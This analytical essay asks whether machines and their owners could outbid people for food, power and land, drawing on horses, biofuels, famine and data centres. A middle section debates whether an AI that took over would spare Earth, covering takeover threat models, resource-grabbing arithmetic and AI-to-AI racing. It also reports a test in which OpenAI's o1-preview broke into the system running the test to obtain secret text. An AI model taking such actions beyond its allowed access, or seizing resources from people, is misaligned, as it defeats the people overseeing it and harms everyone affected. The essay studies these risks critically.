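Engines have already replaced horses, which were workers that needed food. In 1982, when unemployment in the United States was above 10%, the economist Wassily Leontief warned that machines might replace people in the same way. Unemployment has mostly been far lower since then, and his warning has not come true so far. What happened to horses is still a useful test of whether a comparative advantage keeps a worker alive.

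American farms had 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918 and fewer than 3 million by 1960, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). By then, farms had more than 4.5 million tractors, which supplied 97% of the pulling power. As late as 1940, 53% of farms had horses or mules and no tractor.

Tabarrok thinks people will fare better than horses did because engines beat horses by about the same margin at every task, whereas AI will be much further ahead of people at some tasks than at others. The early history of tractors does not fit his claim about horses well. The first tractors could plough but not work among growing crops, and the first general-purpose model that could do so appeared only in 1924. Horses kept a comparative advantage in such work, which delayed their replacement but did not prevent it.

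The decline of horses and mules freed a lot of land. About 27% of America's harvested cropland fed these animals in 1910, as Olmstead and Rhode report in *Historical Statistics of the United States*. The area reached 93 million acres in 1915 and fell to 5 million by 1960. Farmers used the difference, an area about the size of Germany, to grow food and fibre for people. They also switched most of another 80 million acres of pasture to cattle.

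Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2007) gives the usual explanation, that a horse's work became worth less than its food. But feed was not getting more expensive, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it. Smith thinks horses were replaced because they needed people's time and urban land for stables. Olmstead and Rhode's figures support his point about time. By 1944, tractors were saving American farmers 940 million hours of field work a year and another 760 million hours of animal care.

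The example of horses therefore shows that cheap food cannot save a worker whose earnings fall even further than food prices, and that a comparative advantage may not cover the worker's upkeep. It is much weaker evidence about people with property or votes. A horse owned nothing and could not claim a pension, so both R and B were zero. Its owner, who often had land and a vote, gained from the tractor. Horses also could not retrain for many other jobs or protest when their owners got rid of them, as noted in a comment below the Bayesian Investor review.

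Horse numbers fell mainly because farmers bred fewer replacements, not because horses were killed. Federally inspected slaughterhouses took only 6% of the 314,000 horses that disappeared from American farms in 1940. The United States had 5.3 million horses again in 1999, nearly all of them for recreation. They were alive because people who could afford them liked having them. A person whose survival depended on others in that way would be in a precarious position.

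### The biofuel boom

The rise in food prices in 2007 and 2008 is a closer test, because people were competing for crops with buyers who wanted energy. Distillers turned 7% of the American maize crop into ethanol in 2001, and forecasters expected them to use about a third of it in 2008. Elliott calculated in *Biofuels and Food Prices* that the ethanol required by law would replace only about 7% of American petrol but use nearly half the country's maize.

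World prices of maize, wheat, rice and vegetable oils more than doubled between 2006 and 2008. *Thought for food* (Malins, 2017) reviewed more than two dozen assessments and found that economists agreed biofuels had contributed to the rise but disagreed on how much.

| Who made the estimate | Which price rise | Share due to biofuels |
|---|---|---|
| US government, 2008 | World food prices | 2–3% |
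| Gal Hochman and colleagues, 2011 | Maize | 20% |
| Mark Rosegrant, 2008 | Grain | 30% |
| John Lipsky of the International Monetary Fund, 2008 | Maize | 70% |
| Donald Mitchell of the World Bank, 2008 | Traded food commodities | 70–75% |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The Center for Global Development noted that the US government's figure is about what one would expect for prices in American shops, where the raw crop is a tiny part of the cost of processed food. The figure is a poor guide to prices in countries where people buy plain grain. Mitchell's figure is high partly because he included indirect effects. According to the Center's *Another Volley in the Battle over Biofuels* (2008), his draft for the World Bank combined the effects of biofuels with those of low grain stocks, speculation and export bans. His published version, which Grist quotes, covers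 a 130% rise in prices between January 2002 and June 2008. On his figures, prices would have risen by no more than 39% without biofuels and their side effects.

Malins concludes that American ethanol caused between a quarter and three quarters of the rise in maize prices, and that biofuels had little effect on rice prices. Two environmental groups, Transport & Environment and BirdLife Europe, paid for the review, but its wide range includes most of the estimates it lists. Biofuels probably caused a much smaller share of the overall rise in food prices than Mitchell estimated, since rice also became much more expensive and hardly anyone makes fuel from it.

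Even a modest share matters to poor people. Staple foods can take a third or more of a poor household's spending. If their price doubles and the household eats the same amount, staples will take at least two thirds of what it used to spend. Poor households that sold more food than they bought could gain, but Malins cites research showing that many more people lost.

The boom did not cause mass starvation. Most of the crops used for biofuel came from extra production, and some of the fall in food consumption happened in rich countries. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated in 2009 that the number of hungry people had passed a billion, but after revising its methods in 2012, it found a much smaller increase.

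Still, the episode shows that richer buyers can make food less affordable without breaking any law or taking anyone's property. Higher prices helped farmers who owned maize to sell but hurt labourers who had to buy it. Voters in America and Europe could influence the laws that promoted biofuels, but people in poor countries who paid more for food could not. If data centres in one country raised the world price of grain, voters in other countries might be equally unable to stop it.

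### Famine when there is food

The economist Amartya Sen studied what happens when such a squeeze becomes extreme. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), he argued that people starve when they lose the ability to obtain food, which can happen without a large fall in the food supply. This ability, which he called their "entitlement", depends on what they own, what they can sell (including their labour), and what law or custom gives them.

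His main case was Bengal in 1943, where he estimated that about three million people died. By his figures, the food supply that year was about 5% below the average of the previous five years but 13% above that of 1941, when there was no famine. Military spending had raised incomes in Calcutta, and the wholesale price of rice there rose from about 14 rupees a maund (37 kg) in December 1942 to 37 rupees the following August. Farm labourers' wages rose far less. Fishermen and rural craftsmen also suffered badly, because few people still had money for what they sold. Peasants and sharecroppers fared better because they had rice of their own.

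Critics of Sen's account, including Peter Bowbrick, argue that the official harvest figures were unreliable and that the shortage was much worse than Sen thought. Crop disease did damage the rice harvest before the famine. But a shortage does not explain why the deaths fell so heavily on people who had to buy their food. That pattern supports Sen's point about income even if he underestimated the shortage.

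Bengal is the strongest of the three tests because the victims were people, markets were working, and a well-funded group of buyers drove up the price of food. But those buyers were mostly other people who needed rice, and they were spending on a war. The case shows that a small plot of land may protect a family better than a job does. Hardly any of the victims had savings, so the case is no guide to how people with large shareholdings would fare.

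Sen also argued that no major famine has ever struck a working democracy with a fairly free press. When drought ruined harvests in the Indian state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the government put people to work on roads and wells, employing nearly five million at the peak. Their wages let them buy food from elsewhere, and the state avoided a major famine. The government hired them because letting them starve would have been a political disaster, not because it needed that many labourers. This suggests that people whose work is worth little can still get food if governments need their votes. Nobody knows whether voting would still protect people if the state no longer needed their taxes or labour.

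### What would settle the question

The most direct measure is the number of people who cannot afford a healthy diet. The FAO estimates that this number fell from 2.76 billion in 2019 to 2.6 billion in 2024, though in Africa it rose to just over a billion. If machines began to outbid people, the number should rise even while the world economy grew quickly. War and bad harvests can also raise it, so it needs to be read together with the prices of land and energy.

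Rent is a better guide than the purchase price to whether competition for land is growing. If machines' owners were outbidding farmers across the country, rents would rise faster than pay. Renting an acre of American cropland for a year took about five hours of an ordinary worker's pay in both 2000 and 2025. The price of buying an acre rose from about 107 hours' pay to about 187 over the same period, mainly because interest rates had fallen and buyers expected land to gain value. The hours of work needed to buy a given amount of electricity might give an earlier warning, since data centres compete for power well before they need much farmland.

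Comparing the rent of a machine with the cost of building and powering it would test Smith and Newman's disagreement. If computing stays scarce, the rent should remain well above that cost. If companies can turn energy into chips as easily as Newman expects, competition should push the rent down towards that cost, and the ceiling on wages would fall with it.

Good wages may not be evidence that people will be able to afford food later. Smith cites a model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which workers remain valuable as long as a few tasks need them, and wages then drop suddenly when machines take over the last one. It would be more useful to track how much income the poorest half of people receive from property and public payments, and how much food, land and electricity that income alone could buy, than to track wages alone.

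## Whether a power that could take everything would spare the Earth

A superintelligence strong enough to ignore votes and property rights might still leave the Earth alone because it had so much else to use. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as the Earth receives, and the other planets hold about 450 times the Earth's mass. Effective accelerationists often make this argument. Whether it works depends on how much a superintelligence would lose by sparing the Earth and whether it would have any reason to accept that loss.

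### What the Earth's sunlight would cost

From the Sun, the Earth looks like a disc of radius R = 6,370 km at a distance of d = 150 million km. Its share of the Sun's light is

πR²/(4πd²) = (R/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

A Dyson swarm that captured all the rest would therefore give up less than half a billionth of its power.

In practice, leaving a gap for the Earth could take far more resources. Collectors near Mercury's orbit would circle the Sun in 88 days, while the Earth takes 365. A gap that moved with the collectors would line up with the Earth for only a few hours every 116 days. The builders would have to steer the swarm, for instance by turning each collector edge-on whenever it passed between the Sun and the Earth. They would also have to keep removing broken collectors that drifted into the way.

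Alternatively, the builders could leave a permanent ring-shaped gap in the plane of the Earth's orbit. If the Sun were a point, the gap would take up a fraction of the swarm equal to the Earth's radius divided by its distance from the Sun, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. That is roughly 100,000 times the Earth's own share. Collectors in ordinary orbits could not keep the gap clear, because every orbit around the Sun crosses that plane. They would have to hover on the pressure of sunlight, which works only for foil weighing a gram or two per square metre.

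Because the Sun is also half a degree wide in the Earth's sky, a window near Mercury's orbit would have to be about 860,000 km across to leave the whole Sun visible from the Earth. Nearly all the light passing through the window would miss the Earth, so a second layer of collectors farther out could catch most of it. Without that second layer, the losses would be as follows.

| What the builders leave | Share of the Sun's output |
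|---|---|
| Food energy for eight billion human bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Only the light that reaches the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A steered window showing the whole Sun | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A permanent ring, if the Sun were a point | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A permanent ring showing the whole Sun | 7 × 10⁻³ |

A superintelligence would give up more by sparing the Earth's matter than by sparing the sunlight that reaches it. The Earth has only 0.2% of the total mass of the planets, but about half the mass of the rocky ones. A superintelligence that wanted rock and metal near the Sun might let sunlight reach the Earth for a long time and still eventually want the planet's matter.

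### How quickly the sky could darken

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) describe how machines could take Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors. They wanted to show how easily a civilisation could spread to other galaxies, and they assumed full automation, which they thought people might achieve within a few millennia.

The machines begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which turn a third of the sunlight into usable energy. They use a tenth of that energy to launch rock into space, which takes about 9 megajoules per kilogram. Half the rock becomes collectors weighing 3.9 kg per square metre, and the machines need five years to make each batch and put it in orbit. The new collectors beam energy back to Mercury, so the machines can launch more rock.

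On these assumptions, the first square kilometre of panels lifts about 33 kg of rock a second, which after five years is enough for roughly 670 square kilometres of collectors. The available power becomes enormous after a few such cycles, and Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of it removed in the last four years. Pulling the whole planet apart against its own gravity takes only as much energy as the Sun gives off in 80 minutes.

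People on Earth would notice almost nothing for three decades. Daylight would fade mostly between about the 32nd and 36th years, because the last batches would take another five years to reach their orbits. The finished collectors would have just enough area to cover the sphere around the Sun, so the Earth would be dark if they never overlapped. About 37% of the light would still get through if their positions were random. Machines that needed less than five years for each batch could finish much sooner.

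If collectors around the Sun blocked its light, the Earth might not freeze. The energy they captured would eventually become waste heat, and if they radiated it evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much power as it does today. But that power would arrive as infrared, which plants cannot use, so nearly all food chains would still collapse.

### Why a small cost might still be too much

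In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky compares the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth to $77 out of the $170 billion then owned by the French businessman Bernard Arnault, which is the same fraction. Arnault will not send a stranger $77 merely because he can afford it. If he gave $77 to every possible cause, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts.

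Yudkowsky argues that people could not buy the sunlight instead unless they used it to make something that a superintelligence valued more than anything it could make with the same light. He gives the example of Arnault, who would not pay $77 for a biscuit, even if he valued it that highly, when he could buy one more cheaply elsewhere.

The comparison shows what it was meant to show, that being rich does not by itself give anyone a reason to pay. But it is little help in judging whether a superintelligence would have such a reason. In 2019 Arnault's family and company pledged €200 million, over two million times the sum in the example, to rebuild Notre-Dame cathedral because they cared about it.

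Yudkowsky also has to explain why any AI would want all the Sun's light. He expects that if an AI were content with one solar panel, companies would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one. Even a lazy AI might build a hard-working successor to save itself effort. As evidence that training makes AI persistent, he describes a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1-preview had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found another way into the system running the test and restarted the program with a command that revealed the secret text it needed. This shows persistence at a task that ended once the model had the text, so it is weak evidence that an AI would never stop wanting more energy.

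Nate Soares, in his 2023 answer to the question "But why would the AI kill us?", considered an AI that was completely indifferent to people. He argued that it could use both the Sun and the biosphere rather than having to choose between them. He recalled, without checking, that burning the living things on a square metre would yield about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight there. This figure is about right for an average square metre of land. But living matter holds so little energy in total that burning it would be useful only to an AI that had not yet built much in space.

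Soares accepts that an AI that liked people would keep them, as horse lovers kept some horses. But he thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that Soares had left out the most important question. If sparing people costs almost nothing, even very weak concern for them could decide the outcome. Suppose sparing the Earth would cost an AI a share c of its resources, and it would give up at most a share k to see the Earth spared. It spares the Earth if

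k > c

An AI limited to the Sun's output would let the Earth keep its sunlight if it valued the planet at a billionth of that output, but not at a ten-billionth. Even at a billionth, it would not leave a permanent ring. Caring slightly about the Earth is therefore not always enough to spare it, and how much is enough depends partly on engineering.

Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. A trillionth of the world's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more than that on animals they will never meet. He estimated that humanity would devote more than a millionth of its resources to helping weaker creatures get what they want. Humans are the only minds this capable so far, so he asked why AIs should be a million times less kind, especially when developers train them on human writing and reward them for treating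 people well.

Soares replied that there are many ways to care about weaker creatures, and that most would not leave people alive and well. An AI might grant foolish wishes that ruined the people who made them. It might also reshape people into something it preferred, just as a person who could make fish happy might prefer to turn them into cleverer animals. Christiano answered that a kind helper would ask people what they wanted and learn that they did not want to die. Soares then partly accepted Christiano's view, and thought it more likely than before that an AI would alter people instead of killing them.

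Another critic pointed out that, by the same reasoning, an AI could acquire a small amount of human cruelty. If it absorbed a trace of every human motive, it might wish people well but also enjoy having power over them. Christiano accepted that an AI might have preferences about people that conflicted with their own, and doubted only that it would have no preferences about them at all.

Christiano's argument is a good reason to reject near-certainty that everyone would die, because nobody has shown that k would be almost exactly zero, but it gives little reason to feel safe. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares still think it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI would kill everyone, as they write in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* (from If Anyone Builds It). A later attempt to collect the arguments, *What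 are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly “nice”?*, found the dispute unresolved.

### Trade, caution and curiosity

An AI that cared nothing for people might still have reasons to spare them. It might one day meet another civilisation that would trade something for their return. It might also worry that more powerful beings would judge it by how it had treated its makers.

Christiano described an unusual version of this trade. In futures where people keep control of AI and become very rich, they could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over the world, and reward the ones that spare people. An AI that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a reason to use a small part of its resources to spare people.

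Soares objects that somebody has to pay for all this, and that the buyers would need a reason to spend their wealth on humans instead of on countless other things. He also suggests that the AI could kill everyone and keep scans of their brains to sell later. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, each brain would take 100 terabytes and a gram of diamond could hold 5 × 10²² bits, so the scans of eight billion people would fit in about 130 grams of diamond.

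Scientific interest has the same weakness. The Earth has the only known life, shaped by about four billion years of evolution, so a curious AI would have good reason to study it before destroying it. Recording every living thing in detail might take much longer than scanning people, which would favour leaving some of the biosphere in place for a time. But curiosity would stop protecting it once the AI had learned what it wanted or had stored enough samples.

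Caution is a somewhat better reason to spare the Earth. An AI can always take the Earth later, but it cannot bring back a biosphere it has destroyed, so it might wait if it was unsure what it would want in future. This reason holds only if the AI can wait safely and gives up little by waiting. Carl Shulman, another researcher, thinks staying safe would take few resources, because a mature AI civilisation could assign each person several superintelligent guards that together use little energy compared with the person's body. A young AI would not have that many guards available, so this argument does not cover it.

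### Why the early years matter most

A superintelligence with a finished Dyson swarm could spare the Earth and give up very little of its energy. But it would have to start building from the Earth, where nearly all the mines, power stations and chip factories are. At that stage, the Earth would supply most of its land and energy. It might double its industry sooner by covering cropland with solar panels, or by letting waste heat build up until the planet was too hot for people.

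Once an AI had factories on the Moon and Mercury, it would have little reason to hurry back for the Earth's rock. Lifting a kilogram out of the Earth's gravity takes about 63 megajoules, seven times as much as on Mercury and over twenty times as much as on the Moon. The greatest danger to the biosphere would therefore come before the AI had a large industry in space, and perhaps again much later, when it had used up the smaller planets.

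Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research in 2025, describes this industrial expansion as one of the main ways people could die. People would survive it only if the AIs wanted to keep them alive strongly enough to accept what they would lose by doing so.

Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. The delay could be short because Armstrong and Sandberg's plan starts with only a square kilometre of panels on Mercury. But the first machines sent there would have to make everything they needed, including computer chips. If they could not, the AI would need to expand its factories on Earth for longer.

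A patient AI that wanted to fill the universe would lose much more by delaying than by leaving the Earth its sunlight. The expansion of space carries galaxies out of reach, and the philosopher Toby Ord has estimated the loss at about one part in five billion a year. If the AI waited a month, it would lose about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of everything it could reach. If it waited one second, it would still lose over ten trillion times as much as it would by leaving the Earth its sunlight for ever, because the Sun is only one of about 10²¹ stars within reach.

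On these figures, whether slight concern would keep the Earth habitable depends on how slight it is. An AI willing to give up a billionth of everything would accept a delay of five years, but one willing to give up only a trillionth would wait less than two days. If the true delay is a month, a trillionth is not enough, even though the sunlight the Earth needs is well under a trillionth of everything. An AI that wanted quick results would accept even less delay.

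Competition makes delay costlier still. Suppose two equal AIs race to expand, each doubling its industry every D months, and one loses d months by protecting the Earth. If neither catches up or attacks the other, the careful one ends with a share of

1/(1 + 2^(d/D))

When industry doubles every year, a month's delay cuts an AI's share from 50% to 48.6%. When industry doubles every month, the same delay cuts it to a third. Both losses are far greater than the half-billionth in the sunlight argument. Each AI might prefer a living Earth and still help to destroy it, unless the two could agree on limits and check that the other was keeping to them. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason people would die after a takeover.

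In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that industrial growth would kill people as bystanders, because they would fight back, so he expects either fairly few deaths or complete extinction. People would probably resist if machines were destroying their farms, but the prospect of resistance would also give an AI that was still weak a reason to attack them first.

### What spared weaker creatures in the past

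People often use animals and colonial history to predict how a superintelligence would treat humanity. These cases can help explain why the stronger side spared the weaker one, but they do not show how common each outcome would be, because people choose examples that suit their argument and easily forget species that died out long ago.

Builders pave over ants' nests without hating ants. Ants remain common because they are small, breed fast and can live on land that people have no plans for. Katja Grace has argued that people do not trade with ants mainly because the two cannot talk to each other. Ants could do useful work, such as mending things in places too small for hands. A superintelligence could talk to people, so trade would at least be possible. But people need much more land than ants do, and machines that kept expanding might leave very little of it unused.

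In Ethiopia, wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys and rarely attack the young, although they could eat them. Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues reported in 2015 that wolves caught rodents in 67% of attempts among geladas, compared with 25% elsewhere. The wolves gain more from living geladas than from eating them, and they cannot replace the geladas' help with a machine. A superintelligence could probably replace whatever help it got from people, so this kind of protection might not last.

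Farmers protect honeybees because pollinating crops by hand or machine would be expensive. But a species' usefulness does much less to protect its relatives. The world has more managed honeybee colonies than it had in 1961, while many wild bee species have declined.

The British colonisation of Australia is a closer comparison because the two sides could talk and the stronger one professed some concern for the weaker. In 1787 the British government instructed the colony's first governor to ensure that settlers treated Aboriginal people with "amity and kindness". Australia was huge and the settlers were few, but they took the well-watered land first because it was the best pasture for their sheep. Disease, killings and the loss of land reduced the Aboriginal population from at least several hundred thousand in 1788 to fewer than 100,000 by the early twentieth century.

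On northern cattle stations, many Aboriginal people stayed on their land because the owners needed cheap workers. After a ruling gave the workers equal pay from 1968, and as helicopters and vehicles took over some of the work, many owners dismissed them and sent their communities away.

Of these cases, Australia raises the most doubt about the argument that the Earth would be spared because space is large. Settlers took the land they wanted first from the people living on it, even though there was plenty of land elsewhere, and a distant government's mild goodwill did not restrain settlers competing for land there. But the settlers needed land for food and income, while a superintelligence with factories in space might need nothing from the Earth. Britain also had many settlers to control, whereas a single superintelligence might control all its machines.

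### Keeping people without keeping the biosphere

An AI that spared people might still destroy almost everything else alive. MIRI's essay points out that a fraction of the Earth's sunlight would be enough to run all human bodies. That fraction is about one part in 200,000. Even if an AI wasted 95% of the energy it used to make food from electricity, it could feed everyone on less than a ten-thousandth of the Earth's sunlight.

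People could live in cooled buildings on a planet too hot for forests, or in artificial habitats in space. But wild species need daylight, rain and large areas of land with a suitable climate, so to preserve them the AI would have to limit its industry on Earth or move most of it off the planet. If it wanted only to prevent human extinction, it could keep a few thousand people alive and let the rest die.

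An AI that valued wild nature might protect the biosphere but remove the farms and cities that take land from it. An AI that respected people's wishes would probably keep forests and whales if enough people asked it to.

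## Whether data centres already take power, water and farmland from people

Companies have built thousands of data centres, which already compete with people for resources. A data centre needs electricity, flat land and often water for cooling, and it employs few people once construction ends. Data centres use a small share of the world's supply of each resource, but in a single county, or a country as small as Ireland, their share can be large enough to raise prices or delay other projects.

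### Electricity and food energy on one scale

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. In April 2026 it projected 950 TWh for 2030, about 3% of world demand, and its November outlook put the figure at 1,000 TWh. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average power:

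485 TWh ÷ 8,760 h ≈ 55 GW

1,000 TWh ÷ 8,760 h ≈ 114 GW

Eight billion people need about 800 GW of food energy. Data centres now use 55 GW, about 7% of that amount, and would use 14% by 2030. The present 55 GW equals the food energy of 550 million people, but hardly any of it comes from crops. It is also only about 0.3% of the 20 terawatts that technology uses altogether. Counting the energy lost in power stations makes the share somewhat higher, though still under 1%.

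The growth in data centres' electricity use is more striking than the amount. They used 17% more in 2025 than the year before, and those built for AI used 50% more. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but total use rose because people used AI more and moved on to video and long tasks for AI agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short written answer. Jevons likewise found that coal use rose when steam engines became more efficient.

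Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, compared machines' electricity with people's food at a summit in India in February 2026. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, counting 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he thought it fairer to compare the energy a person and a trained AI each use to answer a question, and that he said AI had probably caught up on that measure.

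A human body running on 100 W uses about 17,500 kilowatt-hours in 20 years, which the world's data centres use in just over a second. Altman may well be right about a single question. In 2025 he put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, which a human body uses in 12 seconds.

The title of Tom's Hardware's *AI energy efficiency comparisons unfair, bleats Sam Altman* shows how some of the press received the remark. The main problem with the comparison is that someone who hands a question to a machine still needs to eat, so the machine's electricity comes on top of the food. Using machines instead would save energy only if there were fewer people. Altman did not suggest that, and he called for a fast move to nuclear, wind and solar power. But his comparison treats food as an input to work, as Korinek's model does, and in that model people lose out once machines do enough work relative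 to their own upkeep.

### Who pays for the extra power

A large new customer can make electricity cheaper or dearer for everyone else. Retail prices have to cover the average cost of the whole system, including power stations and wires that cost the same however much people use them. Suppose a grid sells an amount Q at an average price p, and data centres add demand q at an extra cost C. The new average price is

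(pQ + C)/(Q + q)

This is lower than p only if C/q, the cost of each extra unit, is lower than p.

Suppose a grid sells 100 TWh a year at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, and data centres add another 10 TWh. If the grid has spare capacity and can supply the extra power for 9 cents, the average price falls to 11.7 cents. If it must build new lines and power stations, and the extra power costs 18 cents, the average rises to 12.5 cents. If the utility spends $600 million a year on new equipment and the data centres never open, the other customers pay 12.6 cents.

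American researchers have found evidence of both falling and rising electricity prices. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) compares states between 2015 and 2024. All three researchers work at EPRI, a research institute that electricity companies largely fund. Developers may prefer places where power is cheap, which could hide any price rises that data centres cause, so the study uses the length of motorway that the government had planned for each state in 1947. Fibre-optic cables later followed the motorways, and data centres followed the cables. The method works only if the 1947 plan affects today's electricity prices solely through data centres. The study allows for population and economic activity, but motorways changed so much about where people live and work that it is hard to be sure the plan had no other effect on prices.

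In *Who Pays for Growth?*, Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied individual utilities instead of whole states and found that prices rose after data centres arrived. The rise was largest, at 5.6%, among investor-owned utilities, and smaller where the new demand made better use of existing equipment. Nordqvist (2026), in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, reports that researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania also found an increase. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, modelled wholesale prices, which utilities pay for power before adding the cost of local wires. EconoTimes reported their results in *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026).

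| Study | Period | Estimated effect of data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | 2015–2024 | Household prices 3.5% lower for each doubling of data centre capacity |
| Meeks and colleagues | 2010–2024 | Household prices 2.1% higher |
| Harvard and Pennsylvania, in Nordqvist | 2020–2025 | Household prices $1.70 per megawatt-hour higher |
| Kay and colleagues | To 2025 | Wholesale prices 6.9% higher, and 15% in Northern Virginia |

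These estimates disagree on whether data centres raise or lower household bills, but the effects are all small. On the Harvard and Pennsylvania figures, a household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay an extra $17, which is 4% of the rise in household prices over those five years. Serguei Netessine, one of the researchers, blames most of the rest on gas prices, ageing grids and repairs after fires and hurricanes.

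Most of the data predate the largest AI projects. American household electricity prices roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024, then rose 6% in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation, according to Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates*. In Virginia, which has the most data centres of any state, prices rose more slowly than average until 2024, but Fortune (2026) reports that they have since risen more than 13% in a year. Other causes may explain part of that increase, but Watten and colleagues warn that their result could reverse if demand outruns the supply of turbines and transformers, or if data centres that utilities have prepared for are never built.

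The pressure is easiest to see in PJM, the grid that serves 67 million people in 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C. PJM pays power stations in advance to be ready when demand peaks, and the price of this capacity rose about elevenfold in two years. PJM's independent monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the cost in four yearly auctions to data centres, according to Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are hiking electric bills for millions*. That is about $110 a year for each person the grid serves, although businesses, including the data centres, pay a good part of it. PJM had estimated that higher capacity costs would add 1.5 to 5% to some household bills.

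The rules for sharing costs can matter as much as the costs themselves. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University studied four large American grids and found that the growth of data centres added $8.25 billion to infrastructure costs in 2025. Data centres paid only 38% of this, and other customers paid the remaining $5.13 billion. Kantra explains in *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs* that utilities often divide such costs according to past consumption, and a data centre that has not been built yet has none. Feng and You also found that data centres could reduce the need for expensive upgrades by using less power in just 22 peak hours a year. Much of the present competition is therefore over use of the grid at peak times, and companies could ease it at little cost.

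A utility with about 49,000 customers near Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, is losing its main supplier. Live in the Future reports that the supplier, NV Energy, will stop selling it power in May 2027 because it needs the capacity for data centres near Reno. The utility can buy electricity elsewhere, so nobody need go without power, but its customers are losing a source of it to data centres.

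### A country where data centres use nearly a quarter of the power

Data centres use over 20% of the electricity in Virginia, according to Watten and colleagues. In Ireland, they used 23% of metered electricity in 2025, up from 5% in 2015, according to the Central Statistics Office (CSO). Homes used 28%. Data centres accounted for about three quarters of the growth in Ireland's electricity use over those ten years.

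Other customers used 8% more electricity over the same period, so most of the new demand was met by extra supply rather than by cuts in their use. They may have paid more for it, however. A report by Seán Fearon, commissioned by the campaign groups Friends of the Earth Ireland and Beyond Fossil Fuels, estimates that data centres added €715 million to Irish household bills between 2015 and 2023. It puts the added cost for the poorest households at €209 each in the last three of those years, during the energy crisis. FactCheckNI's *Energy on this island* quotes an average of €360 per household for the whole period, or €40 a year. The report's figures come from a model of what prices would have been without data centres. Ireland's deputy prime minister told parliament not to treat data centres as "bogeymen" for high prices, RTÉ reported.

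Ireland effectively stopped accepting new data centres onto the grid in 2021. Data centres' total electricity use still nearly doubled over the next four years because companies kept filling the sites that already had permission. The regulator reopened the grid in December 2025 with new conditions. A new data centre must be able to generate enough power for its full demand, and within six years it must match 80% of its use with new renewable energy, according to ITPro's *Data centers gobbled up 23% of Ireland’s electricity supply in 2025*.

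Those conditions should protect households from shortages, but they move some of the competition from electricity to land. Supplying the 0.87 GW that Irish data centres now use would take about 26 square kilometres at Kleidon's figure for solar panels, and more because Ireland is cloudy. Wind turbines would leave most of the land around them free for grazing.

### How much farmland they occupy

Garrett Graddy-Lovelace and colleagues used satellite images to find out what American data centres had replaced. They reported in Truthout in December 2026 that nearly one in five operating centres stand on land that people farmed or ranched in 2008. More than a third of the centres that companies are planning or building displace farmland.

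A month earlier the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours technological answers to environmental problems, had called the threat to food production overblown. Its analysis in Breakthrough Journal used 428 sites with a known area and power capacity to work out how much land a typical site needs per megawatt, then multiplied this by the capacity of all American data centres. It estimated that they take up 27,000 to 47,000 acres today and will take up 64,000 to 215,000 acres by 2035.

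The United States has about 880 million acres of farmland. Data centres now cover an area equal to 0.003 to 0.005% of it, and the highest estimate for 2035 is 0.02%.

Both findings can be right, because Graddy-Lovelace and colleagues measured the share of data centres that replaced farms, while the Breakthrough Institute compared the area of data centres with that of all farmland. If a fifth of today's centres replaced farms, and those centres are of average size, they took between 5,000 and 9,000 acres. Development of all kinds, mainly low-density housing, took 11 million acres of American farmland between 2001 and 2016. At that rate, development would take the 215,000 acres in less than four months.

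The Breakthrough Institute's count leaves out the land that produces the electricity. A typical site draws about 440 W for each square metre it occupies, and solar panels yield about 33 W, so a data centre that ran on solar power would need panels covering 13 times its area. The 194 GW of American capacity that forecasters expect by 2035 would need about 1.5 million acres of panels if it ran at full power. That is seven times the highest estimate for the sites alone, but only 0.17% of American farmland. Data centres do not threaten the American food supply at anything like their present size.

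Data centres can still price farmers out of particular fields. Graddy-Lovelace and colleagues report that developers' bids have raised land prices in parts of Ohio from $8,000 to $150,000 an acre. At the typical number of megawatts per acre, land at the higher price costs about $84,000 per megawatt, while the data centre costs $9 million to $15 million per megawatt, according to Exame (2026). A developer can therefore pay about nineteen times the old price for land while adding less than 1% to the project's cost. This is a very small-scale example of how Korinek expects the owners of machines to outbid people.

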